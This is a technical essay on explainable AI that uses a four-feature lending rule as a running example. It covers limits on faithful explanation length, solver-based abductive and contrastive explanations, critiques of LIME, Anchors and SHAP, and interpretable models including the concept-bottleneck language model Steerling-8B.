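Another kind of explanation might avoid all these problems, but it would still take up space. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a lower limit on the length of any explanation from which a reader could work out the model's exact output probabilities, whatever form it takes. They assume only that the model runs on a computer and that a fixed program can interpret the explanation. Measured in bits, the limit is

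E[ −log₂ *Q*(*Y*|*X*) ] + E[ *ℓ* + 2 log₂(*ℓ* + 1) ] ≥ E[ *C*(*Y*|*X*) ] + *c*

E is the average over real inputs *X* and their correct outputs *Y*. *Q*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, so the first term, the log-perplexity, is small when the model performs well. *ℓ* is the length of the explanation for one input. *C*(*Y*|*X*) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. The constant *c* can be negative but does not depend on the model.

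In the proof, the explanation and a code for a given output together form a program that reconstructs the output. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can write this code with a length of roughly the output's log-perplexity, so likely outputs get short codes. The program cannot be shorter than the output's complexity, which is by definition the length of the shortest program that produces it.

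If the correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity is 4,000 bits, the explanation needs about 6,000 bits. A better model would have a lower log-perplexity, so it would need a longer explanation. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a system that performs well on a complex task cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful, and that regulators should assume explanations will never be completely faithful.

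The example also shows that the limit can be mild. At seven bits per character, 6,000 bits is about 850 characters, or one long paragraph. The limit can never be much higher than the length of the output, because a program can always produce an output by storing a copy of it and printing that copy. For a system that writes reports or draws pictures, that still leaves room for a very long explanation.

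For a yes-or-no classifier, the theorem's inequality excludes nothing, because the output is a single bit and its complexity is at most one bit plus a constant. "The lender refuses 0000" counts as a completely faithful explanation for that applicant, since the theorem requires only that a reader can recover the output. Suzuki and Wang point out that a global explanation must be at least about as long as the longest local one, but this adds nothing when every local explanation can be one word.

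The theorem constrains a classifier if many decisions count as one output. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applications, the shortest program that derives the correct decisions from them takes 3,000 bits, and the model's log-perplexity over all the decisions is 1,000 bits. An explanation that covers every applicant then needs about 2,000 bits. Only patterns that the model has learned make the explanation longer. If the correct decisions depend largely on luck, such as who later loses a job, both their complexity and the log-perplexity are high, so the explanation can stay short.

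Nobody can calculate the complexity term for a real task, so the limit gives no usable number. Suzuki and Wang infer that the term is large for text, since programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived. They also compare the size of models with what people can read. A model with seven billion parameters at eight bits each has 56 billion bits of weights, which would take about fourteen years to read without a break. The weights are a completely faithful explanation that no one can use, but their size does not prove that a shorter faithful explanation is impossible.

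The recommendation to regulators is therefore reasonable for large generative systems but too broad as a statement about all AI, since the lender's one-line formula is completely faithful. The theorem also doesn't limit explanations that are sound but incomplete, such as "a high income and a clean history mean approval". Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They leave open how short an approximately faithful explanation could be.

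### Which limits come from querying

Better access to the model would not remove the limit on length, which applies even to a model that people can read directly. It would not remove the limits on gradients and attributions either, because the proofs assume that the explainer has computed them exactly, and integrated gradients already uses the model's internal structure. Those limits come from the form of the explanation, so learning about other cases requires a different form.

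The conflict over coherence, by contrast, arises from checking explanations against only a sample of inputs. If "high income" guaranteed approval for every possible applicant and "poor history" guaranteed refusal, applicant 1000, who has both, would have to be both approved and refused, which is impossible. Explanations that hold for every input therefore never contradict each other. An explainer that checked all sixteen applicants would stay coherent whether it returned every valid explanation or only those without redundant parts.

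Perfect rules, which have no exceptions, also pass the test set by Günther and colleagues, but queries can rarely prove that a rule is perfect. With thirty yes-or-no features, a rule with two conditions covers 2²⁸ inputs, or about 268 million. An explainer whose only information about the model comes from queries must test all of them to rule out an exception. If features are continuous, it can never finish. An explainer with access to the model's internals may be able to prove the rule without testing each input.

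## Exact explanations computed from a model's internals

Anyone who knows the lender's formula, history AND (income OR guarantor), can prove without checking any applicants that a clean history and a high income guarantee approval. If both are true, the formula is true whatever the other two facts are. Researchers in logic-based explanation do the same with much larger models. They translate the trained model into constraints and pass these to a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting the constraints or proves that none exists. The resulting explanation is still post-hoc, but it describes the model itself rather than a surrogate.

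### Features that settle a decision and features that can overturn it

Two definitions underlie most of this work, and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, states both. An abductive explanation answers the question "Why this output?" For a model *f* and an input *x*, it is a set *A* of features such that

for every input *z*: if *zᵢ* = *xᵢ* for all *i* in *A*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

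A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why not another output?" It is a set *C* of features such that

for some input *z*: *zᵢ* = *xᵢ* for all *i* outside *C*, and *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from a set makes its condition fail. A minimal set isn't always the smallest one.

Applicant 1111 has two abductive explanations, {income, history} and {history, guarantor}. The applicant also has two contrastive explanations, {history} and {income, guarantor}, because the lender would refuse the loan if the history were poor, or if the applicant had neither a high income nor a guarantor. Each abductive explanation is perfectly sound but incomplete.

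Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. For example, {income, history} shares history with {history} and income with {income, guarantor}. If a pair shared no feature, some change to the contrastive features would alter the decision while the unchanged abductive features guaranteed that it stayed the same, which is impossible. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a program that has a complete list of one kind can derive the other.

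For applicant 0000, the two lists are swapped. {history} and {income, guarantor} each explain the refusal, while {income, history} and {history, guarantor} are the sets of changes that lead to approval. A refused applicant who wants to know what to do therefore needs a contrastive explanation.

A contrastive explanation shows only that some change to its features would alter the output. If the lender recorded exact incomes, {income} could be a contrastive explanation for applicant 0110 even though earning one more dollar would make no difference. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, turn such an explanation into a guarantee. They take an input that the change would produce and find an abductive explanation for its output. For input 1110, that explanation is {income, history}. The lender can then promise applicant 0110 approval with a high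 income as long as the credit history stays clean, whether or not the applicant still owns a home. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular counterfactual explainers, and they could guarantee the new output for more than one input.

### Dropping features one at a time

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all the applicant's feature values and try to do without each in turn. After dropping a feature, the program asks the solver whether the output can now change. If it can, the program restores the feature. For applicant 1111, the steps are:

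| Feature dropped | Values still fixed | Can the lender refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | clean history, home, guarantor | no | leave income out |
| History | home, guarantor | yes, for example 0011 | restore history |
| Home | clean history, guarantor | no | leave home out |
| Guarantor | clean history | yes, for example 0110 | restore guarantor |

The result is {history, guarantor}. If the program had tried the guarantor before income, it would have returned {income, history}, so the order determines which explanation the applicant sees.

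The program can't save time by testing each feature separately and then dropping all those that pass. The explanation for applicant 1111 can omit either the high income or the guarantor, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together.

With a larger model, the solver can often rule out many inputs at once. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) use a toy model in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has a one-question tree that gives it a score, and the model picks the class with the highest score. When the animal gives milk, "mammal" scores 0.3615. No other class can score more than 0.2853, the score for "bird" when the animal has feathers. "Gives milk" is therefore enough to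 explain why the model calls a bear a mammal, and comparing these two scores covers every combination of the other features.

### The same definitions on six applicants

An explainer without access to the model can apply the same definitions to a sample, reading "every input" as "every input in the sample". *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* does this by comparing the applicant with every case that had a different outcome. In the six-applicant sample, 0011 differs from 1111 in income and history, and 0110 differs in income and guarantor. The other two refused applicants differ in these features and more, so they add no further constraints. An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each difference. Income is in both, so the method returns {income} as sufficient, along with {history, guarantor}, but only {history, guarantor} is actually sufficient for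 the lender.

The paper calls abductive explanations from samples optimistic, because new cases can make them grow but never shrink. Once the sample includes all sixteen applicants, {income} must become {income, history}. Contrastive explanations from samples are pessimistic. The six cases give {income, history} and {income, guarantor}, but the full table shows that a poor history alone is enough for refusal, so the first set shrinks to {history}.

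Finding one abductive explanation from samples is fast, taking time proportional to the number of features times the number of sampled cases. An earlier method took time proportional to the square of the number of features. Finding a shortest explanation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

The researchers timed their programs on 30 datasets with 1,000 to more than a million cases and 10 to 250 features. The slowest search for one abductive explanation took 71 seconds. That excludes an optional preparatory step, finding all the contrastive explanations, which took nearly nine hours on the slowest dataset. The tests measured only speed, so they don't show how many of the explanations would fail outside the data.

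### Grading LIME and Anchors with a solver

A solver can also check an explanation produced by another method. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked explanations from LIME and Anchors for models that added up 50 small decision trees per class. For each explanation, they used the solver to search for an input with the same values for the listed features but a different output. The table shows how often it found one.

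| Data | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Anchors explanations with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% |

In one example from the animal data, a model classed a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by the animal's lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classed it as an amphibian. The solver's repaired explanation needs six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

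The test is stricter than the standard either explainer is designed to meet. Anchors allows some exceptions, and LIME gives features weights with no guarantee that the top ones determine the output. To grade LIME, Ignatiev and colleagues had it choose as many features as a known exact explanation contained, then treated those features as if they were meant to be sufficient for the output. The figures therefore measure how often someone would go wrong by reading these explanations as guarantees, not how often the explanations mislead about typical cases.

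Geng and colleagues later found exceptions to most anchors, which supports the same conclusion. The 99.7% that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reported in 2022 matches the German credit figure in the table, so it may not be separate evidence.

Making the explanations exact made them longer. For German credit, Anchors used an average of 2.2 of the 21 features, while the exact explanations used 9.0. Searching for the shortest exact explanation reduced the average to 6.3 features but raised the average repair time from about 8 seconds to 63. On the lending data, where Anchors did well, exact explanations needed only 1.4 features on average.

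### TreeSHAP and the choice of comparison

Access to the model can also remove the sampling error from Shapley values. The formula averages over every group of features, which makes exact calculation NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), but decision trees are an exception. Lundberg and other researchers developed TreeSHAP, which calculates each average output for trees and sums of trees by working down the branches. Where a tree splits on a feature in the group, TreeSHAP follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. At other splits, its standard version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each.

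The lender's rule can be written as a decision tree that splits on history, then income, then guarantor. If all sixteen applicants are in the training data and no feature is fixed, TreeSHAP computes an average of 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375, which equals the share of applicants approved. Its attributions for applicant 1111 are therefore the same as those calculated earlier, 0.083 for income, 0.458 for history and 0.083 for the guarantor.

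These values are exact answers to one question, which is how the applicant's features move the output away from the average over all applicants. Shapley values can also compare 1111 with a single person:

| Applicant 1111 compared with | Income | History | Home | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average of all sixteen | 0.083 | 0.458 | 0 | 0.083 |
| applicant 0000 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 |
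| applicant 0100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row is free of error. History gets 0 in the last row because applicant 0100 also has a clean history, so history can't account for the different outcomes. A reader who took that 0 to mean that the lender ignores credit history would be badly wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that attributions with different baselines can disagree and both be correct. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the function that assigns a value to each group of features. TreeSHAP's exactness doesn't help a reader who has a different comparison in mind, so anyone publishing Shapley values should state the comparison used. *We need to explain our explanations* proposes a standard card for disclosing such choices.

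### The logic-based case against SHAP

Some researchers in logic-based explanation object to the usual comparison with an average, even when the calculation is exact. They call a feature relevant to an output if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, in which case it also appears in at least one contrastive explanation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that an attribution should at least give irrelevant features a value of zero and relevant features a nonzero value. SHAP's game does not ensure either. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

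Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

| | Second feature is 0 | Second feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First feature is 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. The first feature guarantees this output by itself, and the second then makes no difference. But the Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. The first feature's value is 0 because fixing it raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second is still free, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already fixed, and these two effects cancel out.

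The lender's model has a milder case. Applicant 1100 gets a loan because of a high income and a clean history. The missing guarantor is irrelevant, since adding one would change nothing, yet its Shapley value is −0.083. This value correctly reflects that lacking a guarantor lowers an applicant's chances when the other facts are unknown. It misleads only if applicant 1100 reads it as a weakness in this application, which is a natural reading.

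The critics have answered several objections. One is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a mismatch between them proves nothing. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reply that an irrelevant feature never belongs to a minimal set of changes that alters the output, so it should not count as important. This is a good reason not to use SHAP to find out what would change a decision, but it doesn't show that comparisons with an average are useless. Another objection was that the first examples had only yes-or-no features and outputs, and the critics have since built examples with several classes and with continuous outputs. To the objection that SHAP is popular and has produced useful results, Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour.

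Marques-Silva attributes the flaw to the game that SHAP uses rather than to Shapley values themselves. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but give a group of features the value 1 if it is enough to guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. For applicant 1100, income and history then get 1/2 each and the missing guarantor gets 0. For applicant 1111, history gets 2/3, and income and the guarantor get 1/6 each.

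These corrected scores are still incomplete. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a clean history, or both a high income and a guarantor. The scores for applicant 1111 are the same under this lender's rule, but the applicant would still get the loan without a clean history. The abductive explanations distinguish the two lenders, because the second lender's are {history} and {income, guarantor}.

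The scores can also be unsound in practice. Checking sufficiency is too slow for complex models, so the researchers' tool, nuSHAP, can check it on a sample instead. On the six-applicant sample, where {income} looks sufficient, applicant 1111 would get 2/3 for income and 1/6 for history, the reverse of the correct scores.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools' rankings on 11 datasets. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings, and it gives most weight to the top three features. They conclude that the tools have essentially no correlation, but the average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is more useful to a reader, because the tools measure different things and nuSHAP can make sampling errors of its own.

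### What exact explanations cost

A solver needs the model's full details, which a company may want to keep secret, and some kinds of model are hard to translate into constraints. The calculation is fast for a single decision tree, and solvers can handle fairly complex sums of trees. For neural networks, each solver query is NP-hard, and Bassan points out in *Formal XAI* that the deletion method needs one query per feature. Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement in computing plain abductive explanations for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019.

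Progress has been more encouraging on the related task of verifying neural networks. According to Bassan's slides, verification programs could handle fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about ten million by 2023–2025, though they still can't handle the leading models. These programs classically check whether a small change to an input can alter the output, which is easier than checking every possible input. Distance-restricted explanations take advantage of this by guaranteeing the output only for inputs within a chosen distance of the original.

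The restriction can also make explanations shorter. If at most one of applicant 1111's four facts may change, {history} is enough to guarantee approval. The lender's letter would have to state that limit, because the applicant would be refused after losing both the high income and the guarantor.

Boumazouza and colleagues computed distance-restricted explanations for networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs. Their method, FAME, calculates outer bounds on what the network could output. It can safely drop a group of features at once if the bounds rule out a different answer. Loose bounds can make FAME keep unneeded features, but never drop one the explanation needs.

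On one traffic-sign network, FAME took an average of 7 seconds per image and returned 322 features, while an earlier tool, VeriX+, took 185 seconds and returned 338. On a second traffic-sign network, FAME was again faster, but its explanations were longer, with 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+. Hundreds of features are acceptable as highlighted parts of a picture, but not as a list of reasons in a letter. The guarantee was also narrow, because it allowed the other pixels to vary by only 0.01, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

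Another way to shorten an explanation is to accept a probability below 100%. For applicant 1100, {history} is enough at a threshold of 70%, because the lender approves six of the eight applicants with a clean history. This resembles an anchor, except that an explainer with access to the model can calculate the probability instead of estimating it.

But the search becomes harder, since adding a feature can now make an explanation worse. Fixing {history, no guarantor} gives only a 50% probability of approval. The deletion method can therefore return a larger set than necessary. If it tries dropping applicant 1100's features in the order income, history, home, guarantor, it keeps the first two because dropping either one lowers the probability to 50%. It then drops the other two and stops at {income, history}, although {history} alone would pass.

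### Bugs in the explainers

A proof about a model can be wrong if the program that produced it has bugs. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present a software library for explaining tree-based models and state that using the model itself ensures faithful explanations. In 2025 Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested that library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* and reported many wrong explanations.

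PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They admitted one bug, which they have fixed. PyXAI mishandled tied votes among the trees in a random forest and sometimes gave a false explanation as a result. They attributed most of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions.

One example in the study is a model that recommends a medication for people over 5 who are either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the only abductive explanation under the standard definition is "age 25". PyXAI uses the conditions in the trees instead of the person's exact values, so it gives two explanations, "over 5 and no older than 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The study counted the second as an error because being 25 is enough to guarantee the recommendation.

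Both of PyXAI's explanations are true of the model, and each covers far more people than "age 25" does. A doctor who knows that children should not take this medication could spot the model's mistake from "over 5" but would have no reason to suspect it from "age 25".

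## Models that serve as their own explanation

The lender in the running example needs no explainer, because its formula, history AND (income OR guarantor), is the program that makes the decisions. A surrogate's outputs can differ from those of the model it approximates because the two are separate functions. The lender's formula matches its decisions for all sixteen applicants by construction, so nobody has to query the model to check.

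An ante-hoc explanation keeps this advantage only if readers can see the whole computation. Suppose the lender publishes its formula but gets "clean history" from a neural network that reads bank statements. The formula is still exact, but someone refused for a poor history can't find out what in their statements counted against them. If the lender kept the formula secret, it would be as opaque to applicants as a neural network. Sokol and Flach repeat computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models too complex for anyone to follow and models whose owners keep them private.

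The reader also has to understand the inputs. A weighted sum of the pixels in a photograph is as simple as any other weighted sum, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) points out that people learn nothing useful about the model's decision from a single pixel. Preparing tabular data can cause the same problem. If a program converts incomes into distances from the average, applicants can't relate the model's weight to their own salary.

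Finally, the model has to be small enough to read. Sokol and Flach use decision trees of different sizes to distinguish transparency from understanding. A tree with ten thousand branches is fully transparent, but few people would learn much from it. In Zachary Lipton's categories, which they review, such a tree is not simulatable, because no person could work through the entire model.

### Trees, lists and sets of rules

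A decision tree explains an output by the path that leads to it, which consists of the questions asked and their answers. This explanation is perfectly sound because everyone who takes the same path gets the same outcome, but it may include conditions that had nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose the lender runs its rule as a tree that tests income first, then credit history, and looks for a guarantor only if the first two don't settle the decision.

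| Path | Applicants | Decision | Condition that plays no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean history | 4 | approved | none |
| High income, poor history | 4 | refused | high income |
| Low income, poor history | 4 | refused | low income |
| Low income, clean history, guarantor | 2 | approved | low income |
| Low income, clean history, no guarantor | 2 | refused | clean history |

Twelve of the sixteen applicants get a path with an unnecessary condition. Applicant 0101, who got the loan through a guarantor, would read "low income, clean history, guarantor", although the loan would also have been approved with a high income. The path describes the lender's decisions correctly, but it covers only two applicants, while "clean history and a guarantor" covers four. People readily over-interpret explanations, so some would also conclude that a low income helped.

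If the tree tests history first, the number of applicants with an unnecessary condition falls from twelve to four, but no tree for this rule can reduce it to zero. A clean history with a high income is a sufficient reason for approval, and so is a clean history with a guarantor. Applicants 1101 and 1111 meet both. Because the branches of a tree never overlap, at least one branch needs an extra condition to exclude those applicants.

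A path through a decision tree can contain any number of redundant conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, report that Izza and colleagues proved this by comparing tree paths with abductive explanations, which contain only what is needed to guarantee the output. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of twenty criteria, and its tree checks them in turn. An applicant who meets only the last criterion gets a path with twenty conditions, nineteen of which are irrelevant.

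Most people could shorten that path because the tree is so regular. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev expect that on ordinary trees, people will usually fail to find an explanation shorter than the path. A program can find one with the deletion method used for abductive explanations. They argue that decision trees are hardly interpretable if interpretability is measured by how short the explanations are.

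Marques-Silva and Ignatiev extend the argument to decision lists, which are rules in a fixed order where the first one that applies decides the outcome. The lender's list might read: if the history is clean and the income is high, approve; otherwise, if the history is clean and there is a guarantor, approve; otherwise, refuse. The second rule decides the case of applicant 0101, but only because the first one did not apply, so a full explanation must again include the low income. Refused applicants get no reason at all, because the rule that applies to them states no conditions. In experiments on trees and lists, they found that explanations obtained by inspecting the model often had significant redundancy.

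Decision sets, whose rules have no order, can avoid this. Two rules for approval (a clean history with a high income, and a clean history with a guarantor) and two for refusal (a poor history, and a low income without a guarantor) describe the lender completely. Each rule is true when read alone and contains no unnecessary conditions. A set learned from data may have rules that give opposite answers, or cases where no rule applies. The model then needs a tie-break or a default, which readers also have to know about.

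### Additive models

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

*F*(*x*) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

*F*(*x*) is the output, *β*₀ is a constant and each *f* is a curve learned from the data. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. Anyone can plot each curve and read off exactly how much its feature added to a given output. Mumuni and Mumuni consider such models highly interpretable as long as the curves are few and smooth.

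The weighted sum that LIME might have fitted to the lender was a surrogate, and it misstated how much a guarantor counts. Suppose another lender actually computes its scores this way, starting at −0.25 and adding 0.25 for a high income, 0.75 for a clean history and 0.25 for a guarantor, and approves anyone above 0.5. Its decisions are the same as the first lender's, but the weights are now an exact account of how it scores people, because the explanation is the model.

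The contributions are exact for the score, but applicants care about the decision. Applicant 1111 scores 1.00, of which the guarantor contributed 0.25. Without the guarantor, the score would be 0.75, which is still enough for approval. It is correct to tell this applicant that the guarantor "added 25 points", but that explains little about why the loan was approved. Finding which contributions were needed to clear the cutoff takes a further calculation, as it does for a tree.

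Correlated features cause a different problem, because models that weight them differently can give the same scores. Suppose that in the lender's records everyone with a guarantor owns a home and nobody else does. The model could then give 0.25 to the guarantor and nothing to the home, or the reverse, or 0.125 to each, and every person on record would get the same score. The version the lender gets depends on the training program. Each version describes itself exactly, including how it would score a future applicant who had only one of the two. But readers of the three versions would reach different conclusions about how much home ownership matters.

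For this reason, Mumuni and Mumuni warn that weights do not adequately measure a feature's contribution when features are correlated. One remedy they describe is commonality analysis, which divides the variation a model accounts for into the part unique to each feature and the part several features share. In the example of the guarantor and the home, all of that variation would be shared.

Adding up curves for single features has the same trouble with "or" as any weighted sum. Written as arithmetic on zeros and ones, the original lender's rule is

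history × income + history × guarantor − history × income × guarantor

and the last term depends on three features at once. Designers can add terms for combinations of features, but each one is harder to plot and read than a single curve.

### Concept bottlenecks

Since pixels mean nothing individually, a readable model of photographs needs something else to add up. In 2020 Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe as a chain:

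input → concepts → output

A neural network first turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wings. A second function, a weighted sum in the original design, then computes the output from those scores. Training requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the right answer, which makes the data expensive.

The second step is a weighted sum, so it can be explained exactly. Someone who notices that the network has scored a wing colour wrongly can correct the score and recalculate the output. The first step is an ordinary opaque network, so the explanation shows which concepts contributed to the output but not why the network detected them.

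The names of the concepts can also be inaccurate. In concept leakage, a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose the network that reads bank statements scores a clean history as 0.9 if the applicant owns a home and 0.8 if not. Both scores are close to 1, so a check against the labels finds nothing wrong. If the second step has a cutoff of 0.85, the lender will approve only homeowners. The arithmetic will be correct, but every explanation will cite only credit history and hide the role of home ownership. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

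Leakage arises when designers train both steps together, because training then rewards any hidden information that improves the final answer. According to Madsen and colleagues, Koh and colleagues countered this by training the concept network separately and giving the second step the correct concept labels during training. However, the second step can then use only what the labels record. Later designs recover the missing information by adding unnamed concepts, but this leaves part of the explanation without words.

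### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The company released the first version in February 2026, and the paper by Madsen and colleagues followed in August. The model learned to fill in blanked-out tokens (words or parts of words) and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

Just before choosing a token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises the text around that position. Steerling's concept module writes this list as a sum of three parts:

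*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

*k* is the part made up of named concepts, of which there are 33,732. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which varies with the text, and a fixed list of numbers that the strength multiplies. *u* is built in the same way from about 101,000 concepts without names. *ε* is whatever remains. The final layer computes the score of each possible token *y* by multiplying the hidden state by a list of weights *W_y*, so the score splits in the same way:

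score(*y*) = *k*·*W_y* + *u*·*W_y* + *ε*·*W_y*

The first two terms split further into one number per concept. If the model outputs "evict", a user can see exactly how much a concept such as tenancy law added to that token's score.

The equation is exact because *ε* is defined as the remainder, so it would hold even if the concepts were nonsense, much as attributions can be efficient and still misdescribe a model. Madsen and colleagues note that if the model relied mostly on the remainder, the split would be "practically vacuous". They therefore randomly suppress *ε* during training so that the model relies on it less. Training also rewards concept strengths that match the labels and penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts. That penalty detects only linear overlap, and it would not reveal a named concept with a second, hidden meaning.

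A language model tagged 44 million passages, and a program grouped the tags into concepts and named them. Another model then labelled the training text. To test the names, the researchers showed nine people the words most typical of 100 concepts. People found a recognisable idea in the words in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated names without knowing their origin. They gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

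Those tests show that the names suit the labelled passages, but not that the corresponding variables inside the model match the names. To check this, the researchers had an AI judge compare the names of sampled concepts with the tokens that each concept promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), an engineer's trial of the February version, illustrates the variation. In the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", the leading concept for "popular" promoted "popular" and "famous". The leading concept for "Python" promoted programming terms such as "TypeString" and "TypeInfo", which are related but hardly what a reader would expect.

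Researchers can name the unnamed concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examined the tokens that each one promotes and found concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence, most of the named concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45 and most of the unnamed ones around 0.20 to 0.30. A name found this way is a post-hoc explanation by the definition used here, although the variable it describes is part of the model's computation.

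Steerling also links its output to the prompt and to the training data, but neither link is exact, as the concept split is. It links output to the prompt with integrated gradients, which are subject to the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Its baseline of blank tokens is better founded than usual because the model learned to process such tokens during training. To link output to the training data, it retrieves similar passages, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output. They also do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that compute the hidden state are as opaque as in any other language model.

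### How much of Steerling runs through named concepts

The main measure of completeness that Madsen and colleagues use is called concept contribution:

(|*k*·*W_y*| + |*u*·*W_y*|) / (|*k*·*W_y*| + |*u*·*W_y*| + |*ε*·*W_y*|)

The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. The average was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 for the version trained to follow instructions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the February version, gave the figure as "over 84%".

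These figures count named and unnamed concepts together, so they don't show how much of the output is explained in words a person could read. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the measure is 7/8, or 87.5%, even though the named concepts account for only 12.5%. Actual proportions may be similar, since Morishige found that named concepts accounted for 7% to 18% on each token of the sentence about Python, with unnamed concepts making up most of the rest. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single sentence and Morishige does not define the measure. But until someone calculates the named share over a large body of text, it would be a mistake to describe Steerling as nearly 90% explained.

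The size of the explanations is also a problem. In the final versions, each prediction draws on up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, or up to 160 terms per token. Users will normally see only the few largest terms, so the explanation they read is less complete than the one the model provides.

Another way to check a concept's name is to strengthen the concept and see whether the text changes to match. When Morishige strengthened a concept for relations between tenants and landlords, the advice on renting an apartment switched from locations and schools to evictions. But in Guide Labs' own tests after the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to such changes, and the average presence of the target concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a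 scale from 0 to 2. This training makes the model easier to control, but it weakens the test as evidence about the names, because the researchers had trained the model to pass it.

### What transparency costs in accuracy

The concept module accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters. Madsen and colleagues compared the base model's average score on seven benchmarks with the averages of six other open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

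| Base model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

They describe Steerling as within about 10% of these models on average, which is correct, since the six models average 57.8. Steerling trails the best of them by much more. The gap to the average is also larger after instruction training, with Steerling averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaging 45.4.

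These comparisons don't isolate the effect of transparency on performance, because the models also differ in training data and computing power. It is more informative to compare the same model with and without the concept module. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) did so for three sizes of two kinds of language model in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, and found that average scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same. Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison over a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the module causes a small loss that stays constant with scale, but their models were much smaller than Steerling.

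The loss of ability is small partly because the model keeps the remainder *ε*. Madsen and colleagues tried training a model without it, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but the model lost so much ability that they kept the remainder. Guide Labs had reported in February that removing the remainder from the finished model made little difference on several benchmarks. Because one test removed the remainder before training and the other afterwards, together they don't settle how much ability a language model would lose if it relied on concepts alone. Apart from Morishige's trial, all these results come from the company that developed the model.

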